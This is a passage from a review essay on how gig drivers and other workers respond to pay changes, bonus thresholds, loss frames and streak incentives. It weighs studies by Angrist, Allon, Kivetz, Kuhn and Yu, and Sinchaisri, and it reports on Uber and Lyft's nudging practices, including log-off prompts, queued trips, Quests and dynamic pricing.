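Angrist and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that income targeting matters much for drivers. Their evidence is convincing against weekly targets but less so against daily ones. A driver who stops at $150 every day can still work more hours in a week by driving on more days, and the raise did increase the number of days worked. Sheldon describes a similar result from Fehr and Goette's experiment with Swiss bicycle messengers, who worked more overall during a month of higher pay but less per day. The Boston drivers also knew about the raise beforehand, so any targets based on expected earnings would have risen with it.

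### The leases drivers turned down

In each of two later weeks, Angrist and colleagues offered a "virtual lease" to a random 60% of the 1,031 drivers who had accepted the free week. Drivers who accepted the lease agreed in advance to pay between $15 and $165, which Uber deducted from that week's earnings. In return, depending on the offer, Uber halved its fee, dropped it, or added 12.5% to their fares.

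A driver who normally pays a 25% fee and can avoid it by buying a $110 lease breaks even at $440 in fares, because a quarter of $440 is $110. The lease can pay off even for someone who usually makes less than that, since he keeps more of each fare and will want to drive more. With an elasticity of 1.2, the study's formula implies that the lease is worthwhile for any driver who would otherwise take in about $367 or more.

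Angrist and colleagues priced the leases to appeal to about 60% of drivers, but only about 45% accepted. Drivers behaved as if a lease cost one and a half times its actual price. The driver in the example would take the lease only if he expected about $550 in fares.

Ordinary dislike of risk would have to be implausibly strong to explain this, given the small sums involved. Angrist and colleagues prefer loss aversion as the explanation. They suppose that a driver compares his earnings under the lease with what he would have earned that week without it, and feels any shortfall as a loss. The refusals are consistent with a shortfall counting about 2.5 times as much as an equal gain, close to the 2.6 that Thakral and Tô estimated for New York cab drivers.

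Drivers may have not accepted offers for other reasons, and some evidently just missed the messages. More than a third didn't claim even the free week, which could only have helped them. Acceptance of that offer was 71% in the first group and 58% in the second, probably because the researchers stopped sending most drivers mid-week reminders. Missed messages are less of a concern for the leases, because only drivers who had already responded once received those offers, and drivers who got a second lease offer were about as reluctant as the rest.

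Caution about illness or family emergencies also explains part of it. About one in ten drivers who bought a lease didn't drive that week and lost the payment, but the researchers predicted demand from the fares of drivers who had worked. A 10% chance of not driving would raise the sensible cutoff in the example from $367 to about $407. That is still far below $550, so loss aversion remains a good explanation, though the refusals alone can't prove it.

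Many drivers who responded strongly to higher pay also turned down leases that would probably have paid off. A large positive elasticity is therefore weak evidence that drivers aren't loss-averse.

### Money already made and hours already worked

High earnings in the morning may lead a driver to expect good pay that evening, or to feel that he has made enough. Allon and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the rate on offer from the effect of money already earned, using a year of records from a New York ride-hail platform that guaranteed most of its drivers an hourly rate. The platform divided the day into six shifts and texted drivers their rates the evening before. Its records included the rates offered to drivers who stayed home.

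For each shift, Allon and colleagues estimated whether a driver would work, and for how long, from the rate on offer, the money he had already made that day and the hours he had already worked. The platform's algorithm set rates partly on the basis of drivers' recent work, so a high rate could be an attempt to win back someone who had stopped driving. The researchers therefore predicted each driver's rate from the rates offered to drivers with a similar work history but a different type of vehicle. Another team in the company set those rates.

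Higher pay rates brought more drivers out and kept them working longer, while money already earned had the opposite effect. Hours already worked made drivers more likely to take the next shift and to stay longer, an effect Allon and colleagues call "inertia". They had expected tiredness or an hours target to send drivers home.

They interpret the effect of money as income targeting, but they didn't know any driver's target. Their main model has no point at which drivers suddenly stop, only a tendency to work less after earning more. Because the platform paid by the hour, two drivers with equal hours and unequal earnings must have had different rates earlier in the day. Someone who earned double at midday may go home because he has made enough, or because the evening rate looks poor by comparison.

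Inertia may arise simply because a person with a free day can work both at midday and in the evening. Allon and colleagues think such circumstances are too short-lived to affect their estimates. But they count hours worked earlier the same day, so even a circumstance that lasts only a day could produce the pattern.

The results for whole days are less consistent. Drivers who had already earned more that week were more likely to work from Tuesday to Friday but less likely to work at the weekend. Few drivers can have been following a simple weekly earnings target.

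Allon and colleagues then used their estimates to redesign the platform's bonuses. In their simulation, software ranks drivers by the smallest bonus that should bring them out and spends the budget on those who need the least. This put 22% more drivers on the road for the same money, or the same number for 30% less. The gains may be smaller in practice, because the researchers measured them with the same model that chose the bonuses. The ranking is also troubling because it ignores fatigue. Since past hours raise the predicted chance that a driver continues, the software will tend to predict that someone late in a long day needs only a small bonus, or none, to keep driving.

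### Bonuses and windfalls outside ride-hailing

*Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026) tested the effect of a raise on people with very little money. Sellers of *Situation Sthlm*, a Stockholm street paper, bought copies for 40 kronor and sold them for 80. In the fall of 2024, a staff member flipped a coin in front of each of 109 sellers. The 56 who got heads earned an extra 10 kronor for each copy of the October issue they sold through Swish, a mobile payment system used for about 80% of sales. This raised their profit on those copies by 25%. The other 53 got the same bonus on the November issue.

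The bonus raised October sales by 21%, from about 111 copies to 134. A seller aiming for a fixed monthly income would have sold about 20% fewer. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Without the top seller, the effect falls from 23 extra copies to 12 and is no longer statistically significant. It also shrinks when the researchers include every planned control, and the November group responded much less to its bonus.

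Ekman and colleagues also applied the 1997 taxi method to the sellers' records from the year before and got an elasticity of −1.04, almost exactly what a strict income targeter would show. Their measure of hours was rough, because they counted the time between a seller's first and last electronic sale of the day. When they used the weather to predict good and bad days, the estimates moved to between −0.2 and −0.4, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These figures aren't reliable either, because weather is a weak predictor of sales and may itself keep sellers at home. The same people sold more when a randomly assigned bonus raised their pay, so the −1.04 is a strong reason to distrust the taxi method. The comparison is imperfect, since the bonus lasted a month and the regression looks at single days.

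A survey after the experiment is more informative about the targets themselves. Of the 62 sellers who answered, 32 said they had an earnings target. Only 7 of those 32 said they would stop if they reached it early, and the other 25 said they would keep selling. So people can work toward a target without stopping when they reach it. Studies that look for early stopping would miss such targets, but a message like Streeter's could still appeal to them.

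A 2025 paper by Steffen Andersen, Alec Brandon, Uri Gneezy and John List separates the effect of higher hourly pay from the effect of a windfall. As Ekman and colleagues summarize it, vendors in an Indian open-air market worked longer when the researchers paid them a supplement for each hour, though only after a day's delay. Other vendors didn't change their hours when a person working with the researchers unexpectedly overpaid them, although a vendor with a fixed daily earnings target should have gone home early.

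Adamo and Cantarella (2026), discussing the same research in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, emphasize the delay in the vendors' response. They say the vendors first reacted to unexpected income as reference-dependent workers would, then quickly adapted and worked more when the higher pay continued. This resembles the moving reference point in the taxi records. The windfall result is harder to reconcile with those records, because an unusually good hour made cab drivers more likely to stop. Perhaps people don't count money from a customer's mistake as part of the day's earnings.

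### Shortfalls that workers can see

Adamo and Cantarella also ran an experiment with 1,632 people in Britain who earn money by taking part in studies on the website Prolific. They asked participants how much they would like to earn for five minutes' work. Most then did three rounds of a dull task, finding a particular emoji in a grid. In one round, the pay per grid matched the participant's own figure. In the other two, it was higher or lower by a random amount between 5% and 20%. Within each round, the grids kept growing while the pay per grid stayed the same, so the work became steadily less rewarding. Participants could quit whenever they liked, and the screen showed their pay and running total throughout.

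Participants spent about 15% less time on a round when pay was 10% below their figure, but only about 7.5% more when it was 10% above. They therefore reacted about twice as strongly to a loss as to a gain, as loss aversion predicts. Yet they quit sooner when the pay was disappointing, the opposite of what income targeting predicts. Their reference point seems to have been a rate of pay, whereas an income targeter's is a total. To predict whether a shortfall will keep loss-averse drivers working, we therefore need to know whether they are comparing rates or totals.

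Adamo and Cantarella then looked at the same people's ordinary work on Prolific during a recent week. Unexpected changes in pay had much less effect there, with elasticities of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and losses had no more effect than gains. But workers who could accurately recall what they had earned responded to unexpected changes almost as strongly as in the experiment. Adamo and Cantarella conclude that people often don't react to a change in pay because they haven't noticed it.

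If that is right, an app could change how long people work just by showing them an accurate running total of their earnings. The evidence is indirect, because nobody switched the display on for some participants and off for others, and people who track their earnings may differ from others in ways that also affect how they work.

### Who supplied the data and the money

The Boston study has the closest company ties. Jonathan Hall worked for Uber, Uber's Boston staff helped run the experiment, and his two coauthors used the data under an agreement between Uber and MIT. The paper reports that at least one author disclosed a relevant financial relationship. One of its main conclusions, that drivers gain considerably from being able to work without a lease, suits a company that charges a percentage. These ties give little reason to doubt the effect on hours, because the researchers assigned the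 offers at random and registered the trial. The estimate of how much drivers gain depends more on modeling choices, such as treating the refused leases as a real cost to drivers.

Research centers at the University of Pennsylvania, most of them at its Wharton School, funded Allon and colleagues, but the platform supplied the data and the researchers couldn't disclose how many drivers it had. Foundations and the Norwegian Research Council paid for the street-paper trial, and Italy's Ministry of University and Research supported the Prolific study. These two studies are the most independent from the companies whose practices are in question, but neither included drivers.

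Uber and similar companies are also best placed to test their own messages, and they choose which experiments outsiders may run. Sheldon and the Boston team studied how drivers respond to earnings, which is useful for a platform to know. Neither study tested whether prompts in the app keep tired drivers on the road.

### Raising pay and showing a number

In all these experiments, the researchers changed what people earned. The log-off message left pay unchanged, so an elasticity of 1.2 implies no extra driving from it. If the message kept drivers working, it did so in a way these studies didn't measure.

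Two of the studies did show people a figure. The Boston researchers told some drivers, "As long as your weekly total fares+surge exceed $280, you'll come out ahead." That resembles "Make it to $330", except that $280 was the point at which a $35 lease would begin to pay off. The figure always came with a lower fee, so the figure's separate effect is unknown.

Adamo and Cantarella showed people one of three amounts at random (50 pence, 75 pence or £1) before asking what they would like to earn in five minutes. The amount shown shifted the amount people asked for. This is some evidence that a displayed number can move a person's reference point, although these numbers came from Prolific's pay guidelines, which gave people a real reason to adjust. The researchers then based each person's pay on their answer, so people who saw a higher number also tended to earn more. Any effect of the number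 on how long they worked therefore can't be separated from the effect of the money.

Ride-hail records can't show how drivers would behave without prompts from the app. Allon and colleagues mention that Uber constantly reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goals, and these reminders may already have affected the hours in the company's logs.

To measure the effect of the log-off message, a platform would have to show it to a random half of the drivers who try to stop, pay everyone the same, and compare how long each group stays logged on. It would also need to ask drivers beforehand whether they had an earnings target. Experiments that describe the same bonus differently, or move the threshold for earning it, are closer to this test than experiments that raise pay.

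## Field experiments on loss frames, bonus thresholds and streaks

A platform can change how a bonus influences drivers without changing its amount. It can give them a head start on the trip count, label one level of output as a goal, describe the bonus as money they stand to lose, or pay it only after several good days in a row. Researchers have tested all four techniques, though more often on coffee drinkers, students and sales staff than on drivers.

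### Two free stamps

In the 1930s, the psychologist Clark Hull timed rats in a straight runway and found that they ran faster as they neared the food. *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* (Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng, 2006) looked for the same pattern in people. A café on an American university campus gave customers a card that earned a free coffee after ten purchases. Hidden serial numbers on the stamps let the researchers date each purchase. On 949 completed cards, the average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or about 20%, from the start of the card to the end.

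Two checks make it unlikely that customers were just getting into the habit of buying coffee there. Kivetz and colleagues paid 42 customers a flat $20 to carry a similar card that earned no free coffee, and these customers bought coffee less often as the card filled up. A growing habit also would not have started over with a new card, but among 110 people who completed two ordinary cards, the gap between purchases rose from 2.1 days at the end of the first card to 3.1 days at the start of the second, then shrank again.

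Even so, someone who cared only about the free coffee might have good reason to speed up. With two purchases to go, the reward is days away instead of weeks. To rule this out, Kivetz and colleagues changed how far customers seemed to have come without changing how far they had to go. They propose that motivation depends on the share of the total distance that remains,

*d* = (*r* − *n*)/*r*,

where *r* is the number of stamps the card requires and *n* the number already on it. The smaller *d* is, the harder people should try.

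Research assistants posing as café staff randomly gave 108 customers either the ten-stamp card or a twelve-stamp card with two stamps already on it. Everyone had to buy ten coffees. With the ordinary card, *d* starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after five purchases. With the free stamps, it starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.42. Customers took an average of 15.6 days to fill the ordinary card and 12.7 days to fill the one with free stamps. The difference is barely statistically significant, so its size is uncertain, but the value of the reward can't explain it.

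Kivetz and colleagues also asked travelers at a train station about an imaginary card from a pizza chain. With two free stamps, travelers expected to finish the card in 11 weeks instead of 16, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. The stamps made them no more willing to join, with willingness averaging 5.9 with the free stamps and 5.8 without on a scale from 0 to 10. So the stamps may have influenced people's pace without giving them anything they valued.

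Rating songs on a music website was closer to paid work. Users earned a $25 gift certificate for every 51 songs they rated. Each song took about four minutes, so they earned a little over $7 an hour. They could stop at any time and resume the count later. In 371 attempts at a certificate, users ended their visit right after the first song 41 times (11%). At least 262 attempts reached the fiftieth song, and only one visit ended there. Like the coffee drinkers, users slowed down after a reward. Those who earned two certificates over several visits rated 24 songs on the visit when they earned the first and 16 on the next visit.

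These results only partly support the idea that the log-off message works through a goal gradient. Streeter was close enough to $330 for the effect to be strong, but the customers whose cards earned nothing didn't speed up, so a figure with no reward attached would have to appeal to drivers for some other reason.

### Clustering at thresholds that pay no bonus

One possible source is the satisfaction of reaching a goal that other people recognize. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied 103 small menswear stores run by one company in China. Each store's staff, two to seven people, earned commission on their joint monthly sales. Their target was what the store had sold in the same month a year earlier. If they reached it, each person received a lump sum of about $19 and the commission rate rose by half. The rate rose again at 1.3 and 1.6 times the target, but without a lump sum.

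According to standard economic theory, hardly any team should finish a month exactly at one of these higher thresholds. Each sale past the threshold pays more, so a team willing to work hard enough to reach it should keep selling, while a team that doesn't find the extra effort worthwhile should stop well short.

Kuhn and Yu found the opposite when they looked at the last day of each month in stores within three average days' sales of a threshold. A store's chance of landing in the $100 sales band that just reached 1.3 times the target was 11.4 percentage points above the usual level of about 7.7%. At 1.6 times the target, it was 14.9 points above the usual 5.9%. Teams were most likely to land just at a threshold when they began the day one to two days' sales short of it, a gap that was hard but possible to close.

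The company's pay slips labeled the four sales ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and some team leaders urged their staff toward the next range. Kuhn and Yu think teams adopted the thresholds as shared goals. It seems less likely that staff mistakenly believed the higher thresholds carried a bonus, because the monthly pay slip showed how the company had calculated their pay, and more experienced teams clustered more at the thresholds.

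This study is careful but observational, because nobody assigned the thresholds at random. It is still the best evidence here that a figure can motivate people even when reaching it earns no lump sum. "Let's get to Excellent" resembles "Make it to $330". However, the sales staff knew their thresholds in advance, shared them with colleagues and earned a higher rate beyond them. Teams of two showed no clustering, which is a reason to doubt that the result applies to a driver working alone.

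### The same bonus as a loss

Suppose a worker earns $1 for each unit she produces, up to ten. Her employer could instead say that she starts with $10 and loses $1 for each unit short of ten. If she produces seven units, she earns $7 either way. But if she is loss-averse and takes the $10 as her reference point, she should work harder under this loss frame.

An overview from IZA World of Labor presents this as a way for firms to raise productivity at no extra cost, but warns that penalty contracts can also encourage counterproductive behavior. Tanjim Hossain and John List had already argued in 2012, from factory experiments, that simple framing changes could increase productivity. Their trials followed inspectors for four weeks and production teams for eight or sixteen.

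A meta-analysis of 26 experiments, including theirs, makes the idea look less promising. In 21 of them, people produced more under the loss frame. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much output normally varies from person to person. But the result depends heavily on where the experiment took place:

| Setting | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
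|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Between laboratory and field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

Laboratory tasks are short and the stakes small, while some of the field trials lasted months, so an effect that wears off would look smaller in the field. Publication bias could also explain the gap, because small experiments produce widely scattered results, and if journals favor the striking ones, the published average will be too high. Two laboratory experiments with unremarkable results were easy to miss because one appeared in a government report and the other in an article mainly about cheating. Without them, the laboratory average would have been 0.52. A simple statistical correction for missing studies lowers the laboratory average to 0.02, the same as in the field. Such corrections are too crude for the exact match to mean much, but the laboratory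 figure is probably too high.

A much broader analysis, covering 1,568 experimental estimates of how incentives affect performance, reached a similar conclusion. After correcting for publication bias, it found weak effects in laboratories and zero or tiny effects in the field. These results make it less surprising that wording alone does little. They don't contradict the Boston drivers' strong response to higher pay, because choosing to work more hours is different from performing better at a task.

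In one field experiment, the loss frame even appears to have reduced sales. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive their sales bonuses either after meeting their targets or in advance, with the money to be returned if they missed them. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that paying in advance reduced vehicle sales by 5%, or $45 million in revenue, over four months. In the published abstract they are more cautious, calling the analysis "somewhat statistically imprecise" but still reporting strong signs of a large negative effect.

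Pierce and colleagues attribute this partly to the steps people take to protect money they already hold. A loss-averse dealer will give up more to reduce the risk of missing a target, and may neglect other work to do so. For example, he might spend a week securing the last few sales of one model when he could have sold more cars of another. The experiments on a single repetitive task couldn't have detected this, because their participants had nothing else to neglect. Drivers, like dealers, have other things they can neglect, including rest.

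*Pay, Pat, and Clawback* (Yaraghi, Ramesh and Tayi, 2024) provides the closest evidence to ride-hailing. It reports 12 trials with a large on-demand platform that tested cash bonuses and non-cash rewards such as digital badges, separately and together, with and without a loss frame. Each kind of reward raised participation on its own, but adding non-cash rewards to cash weakened the effect of the cash. The loss frame made non-cash rewards more effective but did not significantly change the effect of cash.

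Ramesh suggests in the University at Buffalo's *The surprising way to motivate digital gig economy workers* (2024) that low-paid workers feel shortchanged when praise comes with the money. That is plausible, though it doesn't explain why a loss frame would make badges more effective but not bonuses. Perhaps workers can easily tell what $20 is worth to them however the app describes it, while the value of a badge depends almost entirely on how it is presented.

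If this pattern is general, framing may have a larger effect in messages like the log-off message, which offered no cash and drew attention to a shortfall, than in ordinary bonuses. Lyft has also tested a loss frame on drivers, but the 12 trials are more useful for separating the effect of the frame from the effect of the kind of reward.

### Hours, orders and streaks in Thailand

Threshold bonuses can also differ in what counts toward them and when the count resets. *Designing & Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* (Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment with a food-delivery platform in 30 regions of Thailand outside Bangkok in July and August 2025. In four groups of regions, the platform rewarded either hours online or completed orders, and it set either a daily target or a streak of several days. A fifth group had no extra incentive.

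Whole regions got the same contract for a week, because couriers in one town compete for the same orders and a bonus for some would affect the rest. Each month began with a week without incentives, followed by two weeks with different contracts. This let Sinchaisri ask whether how well a contract worked depended on the contract before it.

The targets varied with a courier's past activity. In the city of Khon Kaen, for example, a courier in the middle tier needed 27 orders on any day to earn the daily bonus. The streak contract divided the week into three segments, and he had to complete 26 orders a day on Monday and Tuesday, 24 a day from Wednesday to Friday, and 29 a day on Saturday and Sunday. If he missed the target on any day, he lost the bonus for that segment.

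#### Why the last day of a streak matters most

The working paper by Sinchaisri models the value of meeting today's target, which he calls the progress premium. The premium is today's bonus plus whatever today's success adds to the chance of a later payout. It is the same every day under a daily contract but can rise steeply under a streak contract.

Suppose a platform pays $20 for meeting the target five days in a row, and a courier has an even chance of managing it on any given day. On Monday, success is worth only $1.25 in expected bonus, because he still has to succeed on four more days. The value doubles to $2.50 on Tuesday, then to $5, $10 and $20 on Friday. He therefore has good reason to try hardest at the end, even if he feels no goal gradient.

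The free coffee stamps sped people up without changing what they stood to gain, whereas the streak offers real money. But the whole streak bonus depends on working Friday, so if the courier is ill or exhausted that day, he gets nothing extra for the first four days.

In the model, a contract also affects the following week in two ways. A courier who has worked many days finds it easier to start again. However, higher earnings raise his reference point, so the next contract has more to live up to. In simplified form, he values a day's earnings *Y* at

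*Y* − λ(*r* − *Y*)

when they fall short of his reference point *r*, and at *Y* otherwise. This λ measures only the extra weight on a shortfall, so λ = 1 means that a missing dollar counts twice.

Suppose a worker normally makes $30 a day, and a week of bonuses raises his earnings to $40 a day and his reference point to $36. If his next contract pays $32 a day, he subtracts the $4 shortfall from his reference point and values the pay at $28, so he is less happy with it than he would have been with $30 before the bonuses. Thakral and Tô found that New York cab drivers adjusted to most of a surprise in their earnings within hours, but those surprises were single good fares, and the effect of a week of bonuses could plausibly last longer.

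#### What the contracts did

Averaged over whatever couriers had faced the week before, the contracts had only modest effects on hours and completed orders. They had a clearer effect on the share of offered orders that couriers accepted:

| Contract | What earns the bonus | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily hours | Enough hours online today | +1.3 |
| Daily orders | Enough orders today | +3.2 |
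| Streak hours | Enough hours on several days | +3.5 |
| Streak orders | Enough orders on every day of a segment | +6.2 |

The study didn't keep payouts equal across contracts, so some of these differences may reflect the amount paid as well as the contract structure. Order-based contracts did better than hours-based ones with the same time frame, plausibly because a courier paid for being online gains nothing from accepting a poor order.

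In ten regions that the platform considered "swing" markets, the streak-orders contract raised acceptance by 22.5 points when it followed a week of daily hours, but lowered it by 0.7 points when it followed a week of daily orders. Sinchaisri interprets this as support for getting couriers online first and then asking them for more orders.

The evidence for that is very thin. Each of the two figures comes from one region in one week, Nakhon Si Thammarat in July and Prachinburi in August. The month may explain the results as much as the sequence of contracts does. For both order-based contracts, the two swing regions tested in July had larger effects than the two tested in August, regardless of what ran the week before. The daily-orders contract also did no better after a week of the daily-hours contract (+2.2 points) than after a week without incentives (+2.9), although the theory predicts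 that it should. Across all 30 regions, the previous week's contract had no clear effect on orders or acceptance.

Of the couriers who reached a daily order target, 58.8% stopped within three more orders, and more than one in five stopped on the exact order that earned the bonus. They behaved much like the income targeters in the taxi debate, but the platform had set their target and paid them a bonus for reaching it. Some would have stopped around then anyway, because the platform set targets close to the number of orders couriers usually completed.

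Couriers on the streak-orders contract were much less likely to stop right after reaching the day's target. Sinchaisri's explanation is that their progress still had value. That gives them a reason to come back the next day, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would keep working the same day, since orders beyond the daily target don't count toward the streak. Lower targets on some days may partly explain it. In Khon Kaen, the midweek streak target was three orders lower than the daily one, so a courier could reach it with more of his usual day left.

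Sinchaisri recommends streaks to platforms whose workers "may stop at local goal". A courier who logs off after earning his bonus leaves a gap in the platform's supply, but a clear stopping point may be the best feature of a daily target for him.

### Do people choose the loss frame when they understand it?

Someone who knows she is loss-averse has a reason to avoid a loss-framed contract. If she expects to make eight units out of ten at $1 each, she would earn $8 under either frame, but under the loss frame she would also regret losing $2. An employer should therefore have to pay her extra to accept the loss-framed contract. But she may also know that she tends to slack off, and welcome the loss frame as a way to commit herself to working harder.

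A laboratory experiment by the team that ran the 26-study meta-analysis tested this. Each participant worked under both frames, in random order, and then chose between them. About three in four chose the gain frame, one in five chose the loss frame, and the rest were indifferent. Overall, the loss frame raised output by 0.12 standard deviations, but this effect came from the minority who preferred it, with no detectable effect on anyone else. That minority were less productive than the others under the gain frame. The loss frame brought them up to about the same level, so they seem to have known that it would help them.

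Surveys and two field experiments also found that most people prefer the gain frame. Two other experiments found the opposite. In one of them, a recruitment experiment by the economist Jonathan de Quidt, workers could accept or reject a loss-framed job, but they didn't choose between it and a gain-framed job with identical pay. Averages can also mislead, because a few people who strongly prefer the loss frame can outweigh a majority who mildly dislike it. The laboratory choice seems to be the better evidence because people made it after trying both frames, though they were choosing terms for a short task and not for their livelihood.

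This matters for consent because a platform normally picks the frame for everyone. A worker who has tried both versions and asks for the loss frame has given what philosophers might call informed endorsement, meaning that she approves of the influence and knows how it works and what it is for. It would be strange to say the employer manipulates her by agreeing. If the platform imposes the same frame on all its workers, most get a version they would have turned down. Offering the choice could serve as a practical check on a scheme. In this experiment, the employer would have lost almost nothing by offering it, because the people who refused the loss frame didn't work harder under it.

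Going along with an incentive, or even enjoying it, is weaker evidence of approval. Kivetz and colleagues observed that members of the coffee program smiled more at the café and tipped more often (21% left a tip, compared with 3% of other customers), but friendlier customers may have been more likely to join. Nobody told the people with twelve-stamp cards that the two free stamps were there to make them buy coffee faster, so their behavior can't show whether they would have approved.

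### Small averages and who is behind them

In laboratory experiments, loss frames have an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, which would move a typical worker from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. The average in field experiments is 0.02, which would move her to the 51st. For most people in most jobs, rewording a bonus probably makes no noticeable difference. The coffee card had a larger effect, about two extra purchases a month for someone who would otherwise have made nine, but it also offered a free coffee.

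Even at the café, customers differed in how much they sped up as their cards filled. A statistical model sorted them into groups, and the largest, 58% of customers, clearly sped up. Another 29% showed a similar tendency, but it was too uncertain to rely on, and the remaining 13% showed almost none. The researchers also bought back 73 unfinished cards, whose owners had not sped up at all.

A small average effect can therefore mean that everyone responds slightly or that a few people respond a lot. If a message like Streeter's keeps drivers on the road for an average of two extra minutes, each driver might be working two more minutes, which hardly matters, or one in thirty might be working another hour, and that driver could be the most tired.

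A platform that tests how messages affect average hours can't distinguish these cases unless it also uses software to predict each driver's response. That software gives it a reason to look for the drivers who respond most. A survey like the one Opitz and colleagues gave online workers could help it identify the most susceptible drivers and spare them the messages, but if its objective is hours online, it will send them more.

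## What platforms deployed, and what drivers and companies say about it

Scheiber's 2017 investigation in The New York Times covered much more than the log-off message. He spoke to drivers and current and former company officials, so his reporting is good evidence that Uber and Lyft tried the practices he describes. It is weaker evidence of how well those practices worked, because the companies kept most of their results private.

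Uber paid new drivers a signing bonus for completing 25 rides. Its data scientists had noticed that far fewer drivers quit after passing that number, and staff in some cities began sending encouragement along the way, such as congratulations on being almost halfway there. The bonus gave drivers a real reason to reach 25 rides, but the message didn't explain Uber's own interest in the number. The drop in quitting also doesn't prove that reaching 25 rides makes people stay. People who dislike the job tend to quit early, so anyone still driving after 25 rides was probably going to last longer anyway.

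Some male managers at Uber texted drivers under women's names because the drivers, who were mostly men, responded more often. "Laura" might tell them that a concert was about to end and to head over. The tip could be accurate and worth money to a driver, even though Laura didn't exist. Uber also gave drivers badges, which cost the company almost nothing, for things like excellent service.

Lyft tested a loss frame to get inexperienced drivers to move their hours from slow periods, such as Tuesday mornings, to busy ones, such as Friday nights. Its consultants showed one group how much more they would earn by switching and another how much they were losing by not switching. The loss version moved more hours into the busy periods, but Lyft decided not to use it. Scheiber reported which version worked better but not by how much, so the result is hard to compare with the near-zero average in other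 field experiments.

### The next trip, already waiting

Both companies also began offering drivers their next trip before the current one ended. Scheiber compared this to Netflix automatically starting another episode. After drivers complained that they couldn't stop even to use the bathroom, Uber added a pause button. But queuing resumed once a driver went back to work and accepted another ride, so anyone who wanted to take one trip at a time had to keep pressing the button.

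Uber's defense of queuing, that it cuts idle time, is a good one. A driver who waits ten minutes between twenty-minute trips completes two trips an hour, and would complete three without the wait. Uber's head of research called the psychological effects "icing on the cake", which is believable for this feature.

The company also pointed out that drivers can stop work by tapping a button. That fairly answers the claim that Uber forces them to keep driving, but it doesn't explain why Uber would want to make them less likely to stop. Neither argument does much to justify the log-off message, since a note about $330 doesn't help drivers find passengers.

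### What drivers could not see

In 2015, Uber drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, and the app showed them the destination and fare only after they accepted. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) is a nine-month study of how drivers experienced this. It draws on about 1,350 items, mostly from five online forums, and in-depth interviews with seven drivers.

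One of those drivers described traveling 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, a minimum fare of $5 left the driver at most $3.20 before fuel and other costs. Drivers who canceled too many unprofitable trips could lose their accounts. Hiding the destination can also serve a good purpose by stopping drivers from refusing passengers going to certain neighborhoods.

Uber offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly rate, such as $22 or $40, if they met conditions like accepting 90% of requests and staying online for at least 50 minutes of every hour. It didn't disclose how it chose these drivers.

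Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber often used the same language for demand it was currently measuring and demand it only expected. One prompt asked drivers who were logging off whether they were sure, told them demand was very high in their area, and added, "Make more money, don't stop now!" Unlike the log-off message, this prompt made a claim about the market, which gave drivers a good reason to stay if true but which they couldn't easily check. When one driver complained that a night Uber had promoted as the biggest of the year was dead, a support agent replied that such predictions are "never going to be 100% accurate".

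Surge prices based on measured demand could also mislead drivers. The price depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who went to an area with fares at 3.5 times the normal rate might get a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times.

Forum users may be unhappier than other drivers, as Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge, so their posts can't show how common any of this was. The posts are better evidence of what the app displayed, because one genuine screenshot shows that Uber sent the message to at least one person.

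### Quests and status tiers

Uber calls its threshold bonuses Quests. In The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quests Are Changing*, an article on a website for drivers, a driver with seven years' experience compares two versions he was offered. The older one paid $195 for completing 80 trips. At his assumed average of $10 a trip, the 79th trip was worth $10 to him and the 80th $205. The newer one paid $60 once his fares reached $875, which would take 88 trips. For 88 trips, he would have made $1,075 under the old Quest and $940 under the new one.

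These were one driver's offers in two different weeks, so the smaller bonus may be unrelated to the new format. But the format does change which trips are worth taking, because a trip count rewards short trips and a dollar target rewards expensive ones. The driver suspects that Uber changed the format because drivers could now see destinations in advance and were turning down long, badly paid trips.

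He advises others to do most of a Quest in the first two or three days and leave no more than ten trips for the last day, which is a sensible way to guard against the goal gradient.

He also says that requests sometimes become scarce when a driver is about five trips from the goal, and accuses Uber of doing this deliberately. He offers no data. The deadline may simply fall at a quiet time, and a driver racing to meet it will notice a quiet hour he would otherwise have forgotten. Uber could settle this by comparing how many requests it sends to drivers close to a bonus with how many it sends to other drivers nearby at the same time.

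Status tiers such as Gold, Platinum and Diamond give drivers a longer-term target. The Rideshare Guy's *How Behavioral Scientists Help Gamify the Driver Rideshare Experience* describes these tiers, progress bars and bonus challenges at both Uber and Lyft. It also claims that the companies may adjust thresholds to a driver's past behavior so that goals feel achievable. This is plausible, and Meituan's engineers have published a method for doing it with groups of couriers, but the article cites no evidence that Uber or Lyft does.

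### Pay that changes from trip to trip

Uber used to pay British drivers for time and distance, minus a fixed commission of 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on location, time, the probability that either will cancel, and other factors Uber doesn't disclose.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines records of 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, contributed by 258 Uber drivers who used their legal right to request their own data from the company. Because the records come from Uber's own systems, they are much better evidence of pay than drivers' memories or screenshots.

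Drivers' average pay for each hour they were logged in and available fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs. Uber counts only time spent driving to or carrying passengers as working time, and by that measure hourly pay fell 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour afterward.

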